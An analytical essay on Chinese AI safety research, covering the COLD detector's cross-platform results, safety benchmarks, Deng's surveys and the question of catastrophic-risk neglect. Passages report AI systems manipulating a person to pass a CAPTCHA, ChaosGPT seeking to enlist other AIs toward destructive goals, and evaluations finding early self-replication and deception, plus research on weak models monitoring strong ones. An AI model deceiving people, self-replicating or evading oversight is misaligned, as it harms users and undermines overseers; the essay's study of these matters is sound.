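The best evidence of how far COLD's usefulness extends comes from a June 2026 experiment at Beijing Jiaotong University. In *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*, Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a Chinese version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on COLD. The model was about as accurate as COLDetector on COLD's test set. They then tested it on 500 comments from each of four platforms. The comments from Weibo and Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle-sharing app, came from trending topics, and those from Tieba and Zhihu from ToxiCN.

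The table shows the detector's F1 scores out of 100 after training on COLD alone and after further training on 320 comments chosen from those it had misclassified.

| Source of comments | Offensive comments | Trained on COLD | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD test set | 2,107 of 5,323 | 79.2 | Not given |
| Zhihu | 230 of 500 | 56.1 | 66.1 |
| Tieba | 249 of 500 | 54.5 | 67.8 |
| Weibo | 163 of 500 | 43.0 | 53.5 |
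| Xiaohongshu | 168 of 500 | 21.6 | 47.3 |

The detector missed 144 of the 168 offensive comments from Xiaohongshu. Labelling every comment there harmless would have been slightly more accurate. Most of the offence was implicit, conveyed through irony, metaphor or puns, and COLD contains no comments from Xiaohongshu.

The low score on Weibo is more surprising, because COLD includes Weibo comments. Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in date, topic and data preparation may explain it. Ageing slang may well have contributed, but the experiment cannot isolate its effect because the topics also differed. COLD's comments came largely from keyword searches on three subjects, while the new ones came from trending topics. Comparing old and new Weibo comments on the same subjects would be a better test.

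Some of the decline also reflects disagreement about the labels. The new annotators had a kappa agreement of only 0.55, against 0.819 for COLD's main labels. When the researchers examined 192 cases where the detector and the annotators disagreed, they blamed the detector for 59%, considered 22% ambiguous and found the human label wrong in 18%. Even allowing for these labelling problems, the detector performs far worse outside COLD than its original score suggests.

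The further training raised F1 on all four platforms because the detector caught more offensive comments, but it also wrongly flagged more inoffensive ones, and its overall accuracy fell on Weibo and Xiaohongshu. The choice of examples mattered, since training on 320 comments picked at random left the detector worse than no further training. So COLD can still serve as a starting point for a new platform, provided someone finds and labels the comments the detector gets wrong.

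### Disputes over definitions

Unlike Deng and colleagues, Ren and colleagues separate "offensive" from "toxic" in their January 2026 review. They call a comment offensive if it upsets or disgusts people, which severe but rational criticism can do. They call it toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a conversation, a definition they take from Google's Jigsaw unit. A moderator who follows this distinction would leave some offensive comments alone.

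They propose grading toxic comments by type of attack, intensity, target and intent, then adjusting the grade to the platform. For example, they would grade a remark that people in a certain profession are "not quite up to par" at giving beauty advice more severely on Xiaohongshu, where they believe users are sensitive to veiled exclusion. If they are right, COLD's practice of giving each comment one label for all settings is a mistake. But their scheme has 108 combinations of grades, and they admit that it involves subjective choices. The low agreement in the June experiment, which used only three labels, suggests that annotators would struggle to apply the scheme consistently.

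Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), who work at the Indian company Infosys, classify SafetyBench as a test of safety knowledge in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*. They recommend using it alongside tests that try to provoke harmful answers, because a model may know that something is unsafe and still help with it. They wrongly list misinformation among SafetyBench's seven categories, but their advice is sound. In a small comparison of its own, the CoAI group had found the reverse problem, with models that were poor at choosing safe answers but often wrote safe ones.

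## Does the work show that Chinese academia puts social norms before catastrophic risk?

Someone who knew Chinese safety research only from COLD, SafetyBench and ShieldLM might conclude that Chinese academics care about insults and social norms but not about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes very large-scale harm through misuse or by escaping human control. That conclusion depends on four premises:

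1. Deng and the CoAI group treat safety as content safety, a property of what a model says.
2. They chose this focus, and the weakness of the models they had does not explain it.
3. The group is typical of Chinese academia.
4. Researchers in other countries worked on different problems.

The group worked mostly on content safety until 2024, and Chinese research on catastrophic risk was scarce for much of that time. But the group took much of its agenda from abroad, and its leader and many other Chinese researchers have since taken up catastrophic risk.

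### The two versions of Deng's survey

Deng and colleagues released their survey of safety research in February 2023. It dealt only with dialogue systems, though in a footnote they promised a section on large language models. That November they released a heavily revised version centered on large models.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Dialogue systems | Large generative models |
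| Toxicity and abuse | A category | A category |
| Unfairness and discrimination | A category | A category |
| Ethics and morality | A category | A category |
| Misleading information and privacy | One joint category | Two categories |
| Controversial opinions | Not a category | A category |
| Malicious use and AI agents | Not a category | A category |

Catastrophic risk comes up in the last category. Deng and colleagues cite Dan Hendrycks, an American researcher who had just co-written an overview of catastrophic AI risks, and warn that agents may carry out commands mechanically, whatever the damage. Their main example is ChaosGPT, an agent whose creator told it to eradicate humanity and establish global dominance. It researched nuclear weapons and tried to enlist other AI systems, but came nowhere near either goal.

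They also write that GPT-4 manipulated a person into helping it with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and that it showed "power-seeking behaviors such as autonomous replication and shutdown evasion". The second claim overstates the evidence, because OpenAI wrote in its report on GPT-4 that outside testers had found the model ineffective at both. But the mistake suggests that they took such risks seriously. They complain that evaluators still look for these behaviours by hand, and they call for automated detectors. Under future challenges, they add that research on the inner workings of models should check for concealed harmful intentions.

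These passages amount to a few paragraphs. Most of the survey's material on testing and improving models concerns toxicity, bias and morality. The introduction also lists "national cohesion", social stability and the safety of people and their property among the things that unsafe output could threaten. This is a concern about large-scale harm, but from the text models produce, and the survey does not develop it.

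ShieldLM, from February 2024, dealt only with content safety. Zhang and colleagues state that they do not claim to cover all of AI safety, and they leave power seeking and manipulation to future work because researchers had explored them less. They also doubt that ShieldLM could determine whether the steps of a biological experiment are safe. The group's method of building datasets makes such judgements difficult because it relies on crowd workers, who can recognise an insult but can't label a laboratory protocol without training in biology.

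### Deng's work since the survey

In 2026 Deng was still working on how chatbots talk to people. *EthicMind* starts with the example of a user who has witnessed an overdose and feels detached and conflicted about it. An existing chatbot answers that it is wrong to keep quiet and let others suffer. Deng and four co-authors consider the reply morally correct but likely to alienate someone in that state.

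Their remedy is to have a language model work through three steps at every turn of the conversation:

1. It assigns the user's situation to one of six risk categories, describes the user's emotions in a few words and writes "rules of thumb", short moral norms that apply to the case.
2. It plans a strategy, such as a direct warning for a serious crime or a discussion of pros and cons for a moral dilemma.
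3. It writes the reply.

The categories are serious illegal conduct, ethical violations, moral dilemmas, social misconduct, potentially harmful behaviour and benign conversation. All six describe what the user is doing or facing, whereas in research on loss of control the danger comes from the AI system itself.

The researchers tested the method on 298 conversations. Three annotators compared its replies with those of the same model working without the extra steps, and for GPT-4o the majority preferred EthicMind in 70% of conversations and the plain model in 20%. The method used nearly eight times as much text per turn. The paper reports that removing the planning step hurt performance most, but its figures show that for two of the three models, removing the analysis of emotion lowered the overall score more. Emotion analysis, Deng's older research interest, may therefore matter more to the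 result than the paper suggests.

Another recent paper is closer to the concerns of people who study catastrophic risk. *Code Monitor Red Teaming* (2026), by Junchi Liao, Deng and Fuji Ren, listed on the ACL Anthology page *Jiawen Deng*, examines whether a weaker model can find faults in code that a stronger one has written. Of 43,677 programs that passed visible tests, 23,081 failed hidden ones. Even when allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the sound programs, the weaker models missed most of the faulty ones. They generally did worse when the stronger model was under pressure to satisfy only the visible tests. The faults are ordinary bugs, not sabotage, but anyone who wants to use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones faces the same problem.

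None of this shows what Deng thinks about catastrophic risk. Researchers tend to work on what they know and can get funded, and they can write a paper about empathy without thinking other problems matter less.

### Whether the group had a choice

The group's 2022 papers examined Chinese chatbots such as EVA and CDialGPT and English ones such as Blender and DialoGPT. These systems could keep up a short conversation, often badly. They could not use tools or carry out a plan, and they lacked the knowledge to help anyone build a weapon. They could insult people, repeat prejudices and miss a hint of suicide. The group measured those harms and had little else to test at the time.

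This defence is limited, because researchers in Britain and the United States had used theory and toy experiments to write about loss of control for years before any model posed such a danger. The defence is much weaker after March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The group included GPT-4 in its first round of SafetyBench tests that year and used it to write ShieldLM's explanations, so the group had access to a model that could plan and write working code. But it kept categories close to those it had drawn up for chatbots.

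Other Chinese teams made different choices at about the same time. The Beijing organisation Concordia AI describes two of their benchmarks in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). SALAD-Bench, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has more than 200 questions on subjects including biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. OpenEval, from Tianjin University, tests for power seeking and willingness to cooperate with other AI systems.

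So the group had a choice by late 2023, and it mostly stayed with content safety. Its reasons may have been practical, since it already had tens of thousands of labelled examples of offence and bias but would have had to start from nothing on power seeking.

### Rules and standards as another explanation

The Chinese government demanded control of content, which is another possible explanation for why researchers studied it. China issued interim rules on generative AI in July 2023, and a national standards committee, TC260, set out how to meet them in February 2024. For example, developers must check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, and 96% must comply. The standard mentions deception, self-replication, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons as long-term risks but, as Concordia AI points out, contains no concrete measures against them.

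The interim rules can't have been the origin of the group's focus, because DiaSafety (October 2021), COLD (January 2022) and the assessment of Chinese language models (April 2023) all appeared before them. Older law may have had some influence. China's 2020 *Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem* directed websites to guard against content that incites discrimination between groups or regions, and region is one of COLD's three topics. But Deng and colleagues said they chose their topics because of the abuse they had found online.

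The group's treatment of politics is also hard to reconcile with a regulatory motive. Political content is central to Chinese censorship, yet the group left it out of both SafetyBench and the public Safety-Prompts library. The group may also have done this out of caution, since publishing politically sensitive prompts is risky in China.

Regulation may better explain why content safety remained so prominent after 2023. Companies now needed tools to check their models' output, and the ShieldLM paper criticises older detectors because they cannot adapt to "emerging policies". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, the first national standards on AI security, finalised in 2025, still dealt with current harms and not with frontier risks, the dangers that come with the most capable models. A later guideline on AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly.

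Official attention has since widened. In September 2025 TC260 issued the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, considered the warning significant but the proposed countermeasures unsatisfying. The framework is not law, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes its updates as a way for the internet regulator to keep its influence without issuing binding rules.

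President Xi Jinping made his first known public reference to AI "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in July 2026. The contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech were not sure that Chinese leaders use the term in the same sense as the international safety community. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that in September the regulator drew attention to loss of control and to AI's biological risks, and TC260 published a third version of the framework.

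The older concerns remain. China has also finalised rules on emotional "AI companions". According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, these rules forbid virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for users under 14. Deng's current work on empathetic chatbots belongs to this area.

### Categories from abroad

The group's early notion of safety was largely international. In the November survey, Deng and colleagues base their list of risks on earlier papers. Two of the most important are by Emily Dinan and colleagues at what was then Facebook, and by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's British laboratory. The 2021 DeepMind paper has headings for discrimination and toxicity, leaks of private information, misinformation and malicious use, and each has a close counterpart in Deng's list.

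The same is true of the tools. The survey's table lists six mainstream safety detectors. Google's Jigsaw unit developed Perspective API, the London company Unitary developed Detoxify, and Facebook researchers developed three others. The sixth is the group's own DiaSafety classifier. *EthicMind* takes its test conversations from an American dataset, and its risk categories draw on work by the same American team.

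In 2022, language-processing groups in Beijing and California were likely to be working on similar problems. COLD is no better evidence that Chinese academics neglected catastrophic risk than Perspective API is that Americans did.

That comparison omits a second, smaller community in Britain and the United States, which studied loss of control and extreme misuse alongside the work on toxicity. The survey relies on this community's work for nearly everything it says about those subjects, from Hendrycks's overview to the tests of GPT-4. In early 2023 China had few equivalents. The claim is stronger if it rests on the small size of this community in China rather than on research on offensive language, which all three countries had.

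### Huang's view of superhuman AI

In *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ask how people could keep AI that exceeds human abilities safe and under control. One co-author is Jie Tang, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of the AI company Zhipu, now Z.ai. Tang had already spoken of working on superalignment, OpenAI's term for aligning systems much smarter than people.

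The paper treats this mainly as a problem of unreliable teaching. One common training method shows a model two answers to a question x, a better one (y₁) and a worse one (y₂), and minimises

−log σ(β·log[P(y₁|x)/P₀(y₁|x)] − β·log[P(y₂|x)/P₀(y₂|x)]).

Here P is the probability that the model produces a given answer, P₀ is that probability before this training, β is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function. Minimising the expression makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. But if the task is too hard for human experts, they will sometimes label the wrong answer as better, and the model will learn their mistake. Huang and colleagues define superalignment as learning well from such faulty labels, on a large scale.

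They propose a loop of three models. An attacker writes questions designed to expose a learner's weaknesses, the learner answers them, and a critic explains what is wrong with the answers so that the learner can improve. People step in only occasionally. The attacker builds on the group's research on content, since one of the paper's examples is a method CoAI researchers developed for generating subtly toxic text. The authors expect the loop to work first in mathematics and coding, where answers are easier to check.

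Versions of the same model could fill all three roles, which is a weakness if the danger is deception, because a critic that shares the learner's hidden aims may not report them. The paper raises concerns about whether the critic's explanations are faithful but does not discuss this possibility.

The paper is explicit about priorities, however. It calls discrimination, bias, privacy, misinformation, ethics and social norms "low-order safety problems", because people can recognise the harm from the text itself. "High-order" problems, such as deliberate deception and the manipulation of beliefs, are subtler and take long-term evaluation to detect. The paper also names biological threats as a danger. The low-order list covers most of what the group had measured until then, so its leader evidently did not think that safety was only about content. But this is a position paper without experiments,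 and it gives high-order problems only a few sentences near the end.

### How typical the group is

In its 2024 report, Concordia AI listed Huang's team among 11 key Chinese groups in frontier AI safety. To qualify, a group needed a senior researcher who had guided at least three relevant papers in about a year. The team is therefore prominent, but not necessarily typical. Its listing is also weaker evidence of work on catastrophic risk than it seems, because Concordia selected papers partly by the kind of model they studied, so a paper on making a large model less toxic could count.

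The same report found an average of six frontier safety papers a month between April and October 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the next half-year. It also said evaluators were paying more attention to power seeking and to chemical and biological misuse, "rather than just toxicity, bias, and content security", which implies that content had dominated before. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, which uses Concordia's database, puts the rate at 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, up from only a couple a month in 2023. Concordia may have changed what it counts, since the two 2023 figures differ, but either starting point implies rapid growth.

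Much of the newer work is about catastrophic risk. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), a Chinese-led paper, argues that people could not directly supervise a superintelligence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* lists papers on self-replicating agents and on safer AI models for designing proteins. The newsletter Import AI described a project in which Chinese researchers tested about 20 Chinese and Western models. They found some risk that the models would help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as early signs of self-replication and deception. The newsletter's author thought the results resembled those from Western laboratories.

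Senior academics have also spoken out about catastrophic risk. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue, all of Tsinghua, co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), published in *Science*. Xue also signed a statement in Beijing that set "red lines" against autonomous replication, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Gao Wen, a leading computer scientist, warned in the Communist Party press that advanced AI could lead to human extinction.

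There is still a serious case on the other side. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) considered Chinese work on catastrophic risk still at a very early stage and expected China's new AI safety body, a network of leading institutions, to struggle to turn its ambitions into influence. A major state-affiliated think tank, discussed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, accepted that advanced AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Statements by eminent professors also require far fewer resources than research programmes. Concordia, the source of most of the figures, works to build up AI safety research in China, so it has some interest in showing growth.

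Concordia's totals show that a substantial body of frontier safety research now exists in China, but not what share of Chinese safety research it represents. Chinese research on AI has grown greatly since 2023, and work on content safety may have grown as fast as work on catastrophic risk. Comparing priorities would require sorting all Chinese safety papers by year and by the harm they address, then doing the same for another country.
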